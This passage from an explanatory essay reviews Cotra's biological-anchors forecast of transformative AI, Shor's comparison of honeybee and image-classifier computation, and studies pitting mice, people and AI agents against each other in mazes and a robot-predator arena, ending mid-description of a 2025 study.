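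Cotra considers every effective horizon length from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for a long one begins with sample efficiency. She thinks a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to replace workers in unfamiliar jobs or do research on ideas that were not in its training data. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters a little after each batch of data, is far less efficient than a person and hasn't improved dramatically in decades of use. She therefore expects researchers to need meta-learning, in which gradient descent trains a model that can itself learn faster.

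Evolution seems to have done something like this. Bees, mice, crows and dogs can all learn tricks that their ancestors never needed, so she infers that natural selection shaped brains to be good at learning in general. Selection depends on whether animals survive and reproduce, which takes months or years to play out. Training that compares how well two models learn might need samples of similar length.

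She works through a smaller case, a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She guesses that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and that each sample would last an hour. The formula gives 3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her text has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, which would give about 4 × 10^26.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would cost around $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it by 2020.

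There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can build a long piece of reasoning out of short steps that it learns separately. Some long-term lessons may be simple enough to learn from very few examples.

If training mixes short and long samples, the average sample length, or effective horizon, depends heavily on how quickly longer samples become rarer. Cotra tries a model with horizons from 1 second to a billion seconds, each ten times the one before. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20 percent and 15 minutes if it is 80 percent. In 2020 she knew of no reason to favour either share, yet the choice changes the training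 compute by a factor of about 150,000.

The exponent α is also uncertain. In a discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, one participant calculated that exponents between 0.3 and 1.6 would make the training requirement vary by about 15 orders of magnitude. The person who replied thought data more likely than not grows in proportion to parameters, which means an exponent of 1, but questioned Cotra's choice to multiply the total by the horizon.

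### Six anchors for training compute

The table lists Cotra's six anchors in order of the computation they require. Each weight is her probability that the minimum training compute, using 2020 algorithms, is roughly what that anchor predicts.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10^27, then 10^28 after a correction | 5% |
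| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, with H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, with H from 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

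The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Secondary accounts sometimes give different numbers. The summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and puts their medians at 10^32 and 10^37.

The **lifetime anchor** multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then raises this a thousandfold to 10^27 FLOP, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary. She made the increase because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets, because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and because human technologies compare especially badly with nature on manufacturing cost. Epoch AI's summary mistakenly presents 10^27 as the result of the original multiplication, without the increase.

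She then corrected all six distributions for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and companies would have spent much more if they had expected to get a transformative model. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28. The correction assumes that investors are reasonably well informed, since companies may fail to notice an opportunity.

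The **neural network anchors** use the formula with 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and a parameter count centred on 3 × 10^14. They differ only in the horizon.

In the **genome anchor**, the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might be able to do a similar search. Cotra doubts that they could design such an architecture soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per time step, compared with 1 to 100 today. She finds it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much of the training has to use long samples. But if that were right, researchers could have trained a model that learns video games for only two or three million dollars, and nobody had done so.

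For the **evolution anchor**, she assumes that an average of 10^21 animals are alive at any one time, each about as complex as a nematode worm and doing 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they do 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. She admits that she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

She expects researchers to need far less computation than evolution did. By this count, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If engineers were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Evolution also involved far larger populations than a search for intelligence needs, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

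### How much experience each anchor assumes

Before any adjustment, the lifetime anchor describes a machine that learns from 10^9 seconds of experience, as much as a person. The neural network anchors require far more. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. At the short-horizon median of 32 seconds per sample, this is 2 × 10^16 seconds of experience, or about 20 million human lifetimes. Even at one second per sample, the model would need 650,000 lifetimes.

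Multiplying by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon, about 20 times her stated median. The same calculation gives about 7 times her median for the medium horizon and twice her median for the long one. She combined whole probability distributions, so her medians don't have to equal the product of the central values. Even a twentieth of the short-horizon data would be about a million lifetimes' worth.

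The gap was much smaller for the models that existed by 2020. Cotra converts GPT-3's 300 billion tokens into about 100 lifetimes of reading. OpenAI Five had about 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar about 10,000. The formula requires so much more data because a transformative model would be far larger, and Cotra assumes that larger models need more data. Her forecast therefore depends more on whether data requirements keep growing with model size than on how inefficient the models of 2020 were.

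Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor doesn't assume human sample efficiency either. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second could process 10^11 seconds of experience with 10^27 FLOP, which is 100 lifetimes, the same as GPT-3. With 10^28 FLOP it could process 1,000 lifetimes. This anchor doesn't fix the size of the model, so a smaller one could process more experience with the same computation. Cotra thought the anchor could prove right in two ways. A model ten thousand times smaller than she expected might be enough, if it could learn from samples of a few seconds. Or researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized model on vastly less data than the trend predicts. She considered both unlikely, which is partly why she gave the anchor a weight of 5 percent.

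### From compute to a year

About half of Cotra's probability lies below 10^35 FLOP. In 2020, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much computation would have cost 10^18 dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output. Three trends bring the cost within reach, as Epoch AI sets out:

- **Spending.** After a rapid rise up to 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. Cotra took the limit from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
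- **Hardware prices.** The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The computation needed to reach a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. For the lifetime anchor, it halves every 3.5 years and can fall only a hundredfold in total.

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers that found efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012, doubling about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. Effective compute, which combines all three trends, has since grown faster than she expected, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

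A rough calculation shows how the trends produce a date. Suppose a project spends $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and needs the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If compute prices halve and algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years from 2020, the money buys the equivalent of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That amount must double about 24 more times to reach the median. Spending, prices and algorithms together supply 1.3 doublings a year, so the project reaches it in about 19 years, around 2044. The limit on spending might delay it by a year or so.

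Cotra did this for her full range of training requirements and estimated a probability of about 8 percent for transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. If even the evolution anchor is too low, she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century. Karnofsky notes that the report describes the forecast as probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out.

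At 1.3 doublings a year, a tenfold change in the required training compute moves the date by about two and a half years, or about four once spending has reached its limit. A tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s would move it almost twice as far, by five to eight years, because a larger model uses more computation per second and also needs more data. If the brain's true figure were a hundred times above or below 10^15, at either end of Carlsmith's range, the date would shift by 10 to 17 years. Lengthening the effective horizon from one second to one year would add at least 19 years, and Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

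## Honeybees and image classifiers on a few-shot task

Cotra judged informally that vision models were about as capable as bees. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021) by comparing a published honeybee experiment with a published image classifier. She concluded that the bees used about a thousand times as much computation per choice as the classifier but learned from far less data.

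### Why this task

A badly chosen task can make the comparison meaningless. A computer can add two six-digit numbers with 1 FLOP. A person takes a couple of seconds, and Carlsmith estimates that the brain does around 10^15 FLOP/s, so the person uses quadrillions of times more computation. But we can't infer from this how much computation a machine would need to do a scientist's job, because brains didn't evolve to do sums. A task that evolution had already prepared the animal for is misleading in the other direction, because it makes the animal look too efficient.

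Shor wanted something in between and settled on few-shot image classification. In an n-way, k-shot task, the learner gets k labelled examples of each of n categories and then classifies a new image. With so few examples, it must either be good at learning from scratch or be able to apply what it learned elsewhere. This is close to the meta-learning that Cotra thought a transformative model would need. Shor admits that the theoretical case for the task isn't very strong. She chose it mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it.

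She considered several other bee experiments. Bees can sort abstract shapes by symmetry with about 85 percent accuracy, but that task is much easier than the usual machine learning benchmarks. They can learn to pick out a particular human face, but that experiment didn't use different photographs of the same person, so the bees may have memorised the image. They can also learn to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. That experiment was a strong candidate, but its pictures were less like the ones that image classifiers train on.

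### The bees in the maze

She chose an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. They marked about 20 bees and trained them to fly through a maze with three chambers. In the first chamber, the bee saw a sample picture and flew through a hole in the middle of it. From the second, it looked through a transparent wall at four more pictures on the far side of the third chamber. There was sugar water behind the picture that matched the sample. The researchers counted the first picture the bee landed on as its choice.

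The four training pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, the sample was identical to one of the four choices. The researchers changed the sample and shuffled the choices every ten minutes, so a bee couldn't succeed by always going to the same place. Testing began on the third day of training, after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. The bees chose the matching picture 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They did just as well with two new sets of pictures (62 and 61 percent), so they had learned the general rule of matching the sample.

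Shor used the results of a harder test. The sample was still one of the training pictures, but none of the four choices was identical to it. The bee had to choose the picture from the same category, such as a different landscape when the sample was a landscape. The bees were again right about 60 percent of the time, although nobody had trained them to group pictures by category. In a control test with five identical pictures, they chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell.

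This amounts to a four-way, one-shot task, with the four choices as the labelled examples and the sample as the image to classify. But the bees kept getting sugar for correct choices during the test. Each bee made 26 to 28 visits in each version of the test, or about seven for each sample picture, which gave it some chance to learn the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping each session to ten minutes and returning to the original training for at least 40 minutes between sessions. Shor thinks the bees may have learned somewhat anyway. The published averages pool all the visits, so they don't show whether the bees improved.

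Shor attributes the bees' modest scores to their eyesight. She estimates that each eye has a resolution of about 100 × 100 pixels and that each picture, seen from the second chamber, took up only about 20 × 20 of them. This would explain why the bees did no better at matching identical pictures than at matching categories. But eyesight probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues give separate results for two bees, which chose correctly on 26 and 29 of 34 visits (76 and 85 percent) when all four choices were new to them. These two may have been unusually good, but they saw the same pictures from the same distance as the others.

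### The classifier

Shor chose CIFAR-FS as the benchmark for the machine because its images are similarly small. It has 100 categories of 600 images each, all 32 × 32 pixels. The classifier comes from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019).

The image classifier has two parts. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and a linear classifier uses the features of a few labelled images to find boundaries between their categories. The network trains on thousands of small classification tasks, and after each batch its parameters change so that the linear classifier would have done better. At test time, the network stays fixed. The linear classifier gets one labelled image from each of five categories that were not in the training data, and must classify new images from those categories.

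Lee and colleagues report 72.8 percent accuracy on this five-way, one-shot task when they also trained on the 16 categories normally set aside for tuning, and 72.0 percent when they did not.

The bees had only four options, which makes guessing easier, so Shor converted their score by treating an n-way choice as n separate yes-or-no judgements with the same error rate. If each judgement is wrong 21 percent of the time and ties are broken at random, the final choice is right 60 percent of the time with four options and 54 percent with five. Shor's own calculation gives about 55 percent for five options.

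The classifier was therefore about 18 percentage points more accurate than the bees. Shor chose it because, in December 2020, it was the least accurate model on a public list of CIFAR-FS results and so the closest to the bees. She also suspected that the bees were given harder pictures, since two of their four categories were flowers.

### A factor of a thousand

The network is a ResNet-12, which has 12 main layers. Shor couldn't find its computation in the paper, so she started from an estimate of 5 × 10^8 FLOP for a related network with 18 layers and images of 112 × 112 pixels. She then scaled this down for the smaller number of layers and pixels:

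5 × 10^8 × (12/18) × (32/112)^2 ≈ 2.7 × 10^7 FLOP per image

(Her text has 122 in place of 112, which gives 2.3 × 10^7.) She rounds the result to 2 × 10^7.

For the bee, she used Carlsmith's method and his figures for human neurons, with a million neurons and a billion synapses:

- Synapses: 10^9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s
- Firing: 10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^10 FLOP/s

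The total is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Shor counted only a third of this, about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, because she thought the brain's mushroom bodies did most of the relevant computation, and they hold about a third of the bee's neurons. She then multiplied this by the time a bee takes to choose. About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute session, so a visit lasted at most about 30 seconds, and she guessed that the choice itself took five seconds. That gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP, a thousand times her figure for the classifier.

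This gives a brain-to-model ratio of a thousandth, while Cotra had assumed 10. Shor applied the bee result directly to people, which implies that a transformative model would need only 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's range for the human brain. When she changed only this in Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She advised readers to move only to about 2045, because she was very unsure of the result.

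She also thought that the study gave some support to biological anchors in general, since a much bigger gap between bees and machines would have cast doubt on such comparisons. But this test was easy to pass, because the bee's figure could be about a hundred times higher or lower under Carlsmith's range, so many different results would have looked acceptable.

### Recounting the classifier's operations

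Shor appears to have greatly underestimated the network's computation. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, list 525.3 million multiply-and-add steps for a ResNet-12 to process one 32 × 32 image. At two FLOP per step, that is about 10^9 FLOP per image, 50 times Shor's estimate. Adding up the steps for the layers that Lee and colleagues describe gives almost the same total, 523 million.

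Shor's scaling treats the 12-layer network as a shortened 18-layer one, but the 12-layer network has wider layers. *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) notes that this kind of ResNet-12 has 12.4 million parameters, which is more than ResNet-18 has. This ResNet-12 also keeps the image at full size through its first few layers, while ResNet-18 shrinks it almost immediately. With the corrected computation count, the bee uses only about 20 times as much as the classifier.

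The comparison also depends on how many images are counted. Shor counted only the image being classified, but the network must also process the five labelled examples. The bee's five seconds presumably include looking at all four choices. Processing six images takes the classifier about 6 × 10^9 FLOP, so the bee's 2 × 10^10 is only about three times as much.

However, a smaller network than a ResNet-12 can match the bees. Lee and colleagues also list several networks with only four layers that score between 55 and 59 percent on the same task. One of them, with 64 filters in each layer, scores 55.5 percent, almost exactly the bees' converted score. It has 112,320 parameters, according to *TapNet* (2019). Each layer halves the image's width and height, leaving a final 2 × 2 grid, as *Boosting Few-Shot Visual Learning with Self-Supervision* (2019) describes. These dimensions imply about 2.8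 × 10^7 FLOP per image. This is close to Shor's figure, although she was estimating a network that takes nearly 40 times as much computation as this one. With six images, the bee uses about 120 times as much computation as this four-layer network.

The table starts from Shor's calculation and changes only what each row names.

| Change to Shor's calculation | Bee's computation ÷ classifier's |
|---|---|
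| None | 1,000 |
| Published operation count for ResNet-12 | 20 |
| Published count, six images | 3 |
| Four-layer network, one image | 700 |
| Four-layer network, six images | 120 |
| Bee takes 1 second to choose | 200 |
| Bee takes 30 seconds to choose | 6,000 |
| Whole bee brain instead of a third | 3,000 |
| Lowest values in Carlsmith's range | 17 |
| Highest values in Carlsmith's range | 90,000 |

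The four-layer network is the fairest match because its accuracy is closest to the bees', and accuracy greatly affects how much computation is needed. Lee and colleagues tried the same learning method, which assigns an image to the category with the nearest average features, on a ResNet-12 and got 72.2 percent accuracy. Raising accuracy from 55.5 to 72.2 percent took about 37 times as much computation per image.

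Better training can also raise accuracy without a larger network. On a similar benchmark, miniImageNet, Lee and colleagues' ResNet-12 did no better than a four-layer network until they added techniques to stop it memorising its training images. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) lists later ResNet-12 systems that score up to 75.5 percent on CIFAR-FS, and *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2021) lists four-layer systems that reach 62.3 percent. In *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026) describe a small network that generally outperforms the basic one used with the nearest-average method. As such methods improve, a machine needs less computation to match the bees, so the comparison depends partly on the year the machine's methods date from.

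### A specialist against a generalist

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the study but thought it favoured the machine. Lee and colleagues' classifier does only the picture task, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, among many other things, and the count includes the brain tissue for all of these. We should expect a program built for one task to use less computation than an animal that evolved to do many. Shor agreed that this was probably the largest bias against the bees, and said she didn't know how to correct for it.

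Shah also doubted that the bees' choices showed everything they knew. A bee might recognise the right picture 90 percent of the time but sometimes want to do something else. Such a bee would have to choose at random on nearly half its visits to score only 60 percent. That is a lot for an animal that has just flown through two chambers to get sugar, but the two bees that scored 76 and 85 percent suggest that the average understates what some of them could recognise. If so, the bees should be compared with a more accurate classifier that uses more computation.

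Shah's remaining objection was that the classifier would probably fail on very different kinds of images, such as stylised drawings, while bees would presumably cope. One person in the discussion remembered bees as surprisingly bad with abstract shapes, but another cited the symmetry experiment as evidence that they are good with them. Zhang and colleagues found that bees could match colour pictures to grey versions of them, a modest example of the flexibility Shah had in mind.

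A transformative model might also be more specialised than a person, so Shah didn't throw the result out. He guessed that the factor of 1,000 should shrink by a factor of about 50, so a transformative model would need about a twentieth of the human brain's computation. He thought this would put the median at around 2045. Shor also recommended 2045, but she got there by discounting a result she didn't trust, while Shah changed the result and had not yet discounted it for uncertainty.

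Shah's correction is a guess, but a reasonable one. His figure of a fiftieth, or 2 percent, falls within the 0.3 to 10 percent range that Carlsmith considers plausible for the share of the human visual cortex that works on classifying images. But Shah applied his correction to Shor's original factor of 1,000. If we apply it to the recounted figures instead, the bee uses about twice as much computation as the four-layer network, and the ResNet-12 uses about 16 times as much as the bee. The second result is close to what Cotra assumed. With both corrections, the study no longer gives a clear reason to move her forecast in either direction.

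### How many neurons the task needs

A newer model of bee vision gives another reason to doubt that a third of the brain is the right amount to count. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (*eLife*, 2025), HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues simulate a bee that flies past a pattern and takes five overlapping snapshots of it. Signals from 5,625 light receptors pass through 625 neurons in the lamina, 250 in the medulla and 50 in the lobula, the three stages of visual processing in a bee's brain. The signals then reach a simplified mushroom body, where a single output neuron indicates how much the bee likes the pattern.

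The researchers first showed the model images of flowers and natural scenes, without rewards. The 50 lobula neurons gradually became sensitive to edges at particular angles moving across the eye. Twenty simulated bees, each with different random connections in the mushroom body, then learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign in 100 exposures to each. They did better when they scanned only the lower half of the patterns, as real bees do. The model could also recognise human faces, according to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the number of neurons needed for such tasks "staggeringly small".

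The model has 925 neurons between the light receptors and the mushroom body, while Shor counted more than 300,000. By her method, a thousand neurons with the bee's average number of synapses would do about 1.3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, or 6.5 × 10^7 FLOP in five seconds, which is only three times her estimate for the classifier. The mushroom body's neurons would add to this, but most of the 1,000-fold difference she found between the bee and the classifier could come from counting neurons that the task doesn't need.

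Shor may also have counted the wrong third of the bee's brain. In the *eLife* model, most visual processing happens before the signals reach the mushroom bodies, which mainly learn how to respond to them. Her estimate leaves out those earlier stages and includes mushroom body neurons that may handle smell and other functions. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and nobody knows which is larger.

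But the simulated bees had an easier task than Zhang's real ones. They learned to tell apart two fixed patterns, which they scanned in a way the researchers chose. They didn't have to remember a sample or recognise a new landscape as a landscape. Real bees may also use a larger circuit than the model does, so the model is better evidence of how little computation simple pattern recognition takes than of how much of their brains bees use for it.

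Movement also complicates the estimate of the bees' eyesight. A bee that scans a picture gets several slightly different views of it, so it may learn more than a single 20 × 20 image would show. It may get many of these views in its five seconds, while the classifier processes each image once.

### Less data, more computation

The classifier used far more data than the bees. The 72.8 percent version trained on 48,000 labelled images from 80 categories. Based on the settings that Lee and colleagues report, it went through about 21,000 practice tasks of 55 images each, which means it processed images about 1.2 million times. A bee saw the same four pictures repeatedly during its 80 rewarded visits. At five pictures a visit, it had about 400 viewings, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the classifier.

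This is compatible with the bee using more computation per choice, because the total used in learning depends on the number of examples as well as the computation per example. One reader of Shor's study pointed out that she had compared only the computation needed to use what each had learned, when most of a machine's computation goes into training. Assuming that training takes three times as much computation as just running the network, training the ResNet-12 took about 4 × 10^15 FLOP. Even if we count 30 seconds for each of the bee's 80 visits, the relevant third of its brain did only about 10^13 FLOP. The bee therefore used a few hundred times less computation than the classifier to learn the task, although it used more for each choice afterward.

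The bees had also probably seen many real flowers, stems and landscapes before the experiment, because their hive had an exit to the outdoors. Counting a week of ordinary activity at 12 hours a day would add about 10^15 FLOP to their total, which would remove most of their lead in computation. It would also add a huge and unknown number of images.

The classifier needs less data than the bees if we start counting when each learner first meets the test task. It can sort five new categories after seeing one example of each, while a bee needs dozens of visits to work out what the experimenters want. Shor suspects that most of the bees' training went into understanding the task rather than learning the pictures, and their immediate success with new sets of pictures supports this. Lee and colleagues' classifier never had to work out the task, because they built and trained it to do that task.

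Shor thought that a bee's learning within its lifetime was more like the in-context learning of a model such as GPT-3 than like training. On that view, a fairer comparison would be with a general pretrained model that had never trained on this task and received the maze pictures only as input. If such a model had 10 billion parameters and turned the five pictures into 1,000 tokens, each choice would take 2 × 10^13 FLOP (two per parameter per token), a thousand times Shor's estimate for the bee.

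## Mice, neuron cultures and artificial agents on the same tasks

Shor had to compare bees with a classifier that had never been given the pictures shown to the bees. Other researchers avoid that problem by testing animals and machines on versions of the same maze, chase or video game. The results depend so much on the task, and on what information the machine gets, that it's hard to generalize about how much faster animals learn.

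### Ten rewards or five thousand

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice freely explore a dark maze for a night. The maze forks six times between its entrance and each of its 64 dead ends. One dead end had a spout that released a drop of water when a mouse poked it and then stopped working for 90 seconds. Ten of the 20 mice were thirsty, and the other ten had water in their cages. Nobody trained or guided any of the mice, and they could all return to their cages at any time.

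All ten thirsty mice found the water in under 2,000 seconds. The shortest route requires six correct choices, but their early trips from the entrance could take hundreds of steps. After about ten rewards they made roughly a third as many wrong turns, and late in the night about 75 percent of their trips were perfect.

Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with a two-alternative forced choice task in which a mouse turns a steering wheel to report which side a light is on. Mice need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach their best performance, which is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect. The researchers measure both tasks in bits. The wheel task has two possible answers, so it takes at most one bit. The route to the water in the maze requires six choices among three exits, including the one the mouse came in by, so it takes 6 × log₂(3), or about 9.5 bits. In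 the abstract, they report that the maze mice learn 1,000 times as fast as mice in forced choice tasks, but the ratio depends on the unit.

| Experience per bit learned | Maze | Steering wheel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Time, including breaks between sessions | 6 minutes | About a month | About 6,000 |
| Training time, at an hour a day | 6 minutes | 30 hours | 300 |
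| Decisions | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |

The first two rows use Rosenberg and colleagues' estimates. The third assumes that the wheel mice trained for an hour a day for 30 days. The last is based on a mouse making about 2,000 decisions and learning about 10 bits an hour in the maze. Decisions are the best unit for comparing a mouse with an artificial agent, because programmers count every step the agent takes, whether or not it leads to a reward.

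How quickly a mouse learns a task seems to depend on whether evolution prepared it for that task. Complexity doesn't explain why the wheel task is slow to learn, because a mouse can learn to fear a place after a single electric shock, and that lesson is also worth at most one bit. Mice are burrowing animals, and they all explored the maze in much the same way, rarely turning back at a junction and tending to alternate between left and right turns. A simulated walker with just four such turning habits searched the maze 87 percent as efficiently as the mice, compared with 60 percent for one that turned at random. The habits were nearly identical in all the mice, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that they may be innate. An innate habit of not turning back would also make the route easier to learn, because the mouse would only have to pick one of 64 dead ends, which takes 6 bits.

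Nothing in a mouse's burrow resembles a steering wheel. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a mouse in a test box still wants to explore and can do so only by giving the wrong answer.

A mouse's sample efficiency can therefore vary a thousandfold or more between tasks, at least when we count rewards. That variation is as large as the low end of Patel's estimate of the gap between people and AI models. So a program could learn a thousand times more slowly than a mouse on the maze task but not on the steering-wheel task.

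### Sudden insight and scent marks

Some mice seemed to improve all at once. One found the water after 75 seconds, but its reward rate didn't jump until 1,380 seconds, when it rose fivefold. At 2,070 seconds, the mouse suddenly began making five times as many direct trips to the water from distant parts of the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret such jumps as moments of insight into the maze's layout.

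Reviewers of *Mice in a labyrinth* doubted this claim in comments published by the journal *eLife*. The original analysis tested whether a sudden step or a steadily accelerating curve fitted each mouse's rewards better. But the spout's 90-second pause limited a mouse to 40 rewards an hour, so a curve that keeps rising was bound to fit badly, even if the mouse had learned gradually. The researchers then switched to an S-shaped curve, which can rise slowly or sharply before levelling off. They found a sharp rise in six of the ten mice, and the final paper claims sudden changes in at least five.

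The reviewers also wondered whether the mice were following their own scent. A mouse that marks a useful junction might improve suddenly without understanding anything new about the maze. To test this, the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees after four of the mice had learned the route, so that any marks now led to the wrong dead end. Three of the mice still went to the water first, and the fourth checked the wrong dead end once before finding it. For an hour or more afterwards, though, the mice visited the wrong dead end 1.8 times as often as before and collected about 30 percent fewer rewards. They could evidently find the water without marks once they knew the maze, but they may have relied on marks while learning it, which a simulated agent can't do unless its programmer allows it to leave them.

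### People and programs in the same maze

For *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recreated the maze as a first-person computer game for people. The game showed players only one and a half tiles ahead, to imitate a mouse feeling its way in the dark. Players earned money by travelling back and forth between the water's location and the entrance, but had to discover this rule for themselves.

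In an hour, the people collected 16.4 rewards on average and the mice 18.6. People usually learn a two-alternative forced choice task in seconds, while mice take days, so the choice of task can also create or remove a gap between species. Prior knowledge slowed some of the people down, because they had heard that you can solve a maze by following one wall and stuck to this method when a direct route would have been faster.

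Guimarães and colleagues found sudden insight in 5 of 17 people and 3 of 10 mice. Rosenberg and colleagues had found it in at least 5 of the same 10 mice, so the number depends a good deal on how one defines a sudden change.

The researchers then tried a deep Q-network (DQN), the type of reinforcement learning agent behind the 2015 Atari results, and o1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. At each step, each agent was told only whether there was a wall, a reward or an empty space in front of it, behind it and on either side. Neither agent collected any rewards.

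The DQN failed completely until the researchers added the agent's coordinates and the direction it was facing to the input. With no change to its learning method, it then learned the best path after 100,000 steps, which takes about a minute on one graphics chip. The language model found a few rewards in 600 steps.

The DQN probably failed at first mainly because it had no memory of earlier steps, rather than because of poor sample efficiency. A basic DQN chooses each move from its current input alone, and the maze's junctions look alike from the inside. However long it trains, it can't learn to turn left at one junction and right at another that looks the same. The coordinates substitute for path integration, an animal's running estimate of its position based on its own movements. The mice had to make this estimate themselves, though they had whiskers and a sense of balance to help. The language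 model's failure is more informative because its input included the full history of its moves, from which it could in principle have worked out where it was.

Even with coordinates, the DQN needed more experience than people did. The people moved at 1.5 tiles per second, or at most 5,400 tiles in an hour. If each of the DQN's steps covers one tile, a person would need more than 18 hours to take its 100,000 steps. That gap is far smaller than a thousandfold.

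The language model had much less time to learn. Its record of past moves filled its input after 600 steps, which took about seven hours to run and cost $15. A person could cover 600 tiles in under seven minutes, and people took 6.4 minutes on average to reach their first reward. A few rewards in 600 steps is therefore not obviously a bad result, although Guimarães and colleagues put it below the average for both people and mice over a similar time. The result also comes from one small 2024 model, so it's weak evidence about what later language models can do.

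Guimarães and colleagues admit that existing algorithms such as Dyna can easily solve this version of the maze. Dyna, a model-based method that Richard Sutton published in 1991, would benefit because the virtual maze is a grid in which the same action always has the same result. The researchers plan to build a continuous, noisier maze that removes this advantage. For now, the result shows that two particular agents did worse than mice, and a different agent could have reversed it.

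### Avoiding a robot predator

A team at Northwestern University compared mice and programs on a task that seems more dangerous. A thirsty mouse has to cross a hexagonal arena more than two metres wide to reach water while a robot hunts it. If the robot gets within 27.5 centimetres, it hits the mouse with a puff of air. Obstacles block the view, and when the robot can't see the mouse, it drives to a hidden spot chosen at random.

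The first study, *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), used a program that didn't learn. The researchers gave it a map of the obstacles and a model of the robot's behavior, and before each move it simulated possible sequences of moves and picked the most promising. Two mice avoided the puff on 86 percent of 230 runs. The program did about as well against the real robot without practice. The mice had needed days of half-hour sessions to learn the arena and the robot's behavior, which the researchers had written into the program.

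The amount of computation depended heavily on the planning method. To match the mice in simulation, a standard planner had to try 175,000 imagined branches before each move. The team's planner needed about 100, because it considered only routes between places where open space meets cover. Each branch takes about the same time with either method, so a brain-to-model ratio would change by a factor of about 1,750 depending on which planner was used.

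In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) replaced the planner with an agent that had to learn. They trained TD-MPC2, a model-based reinforcement learning agent, in a simulation of the arena and compared it with eight mice. The agent received its own coordinates, the direction it was facing, its distance from the goal, and the robot's position when the robot was in view.

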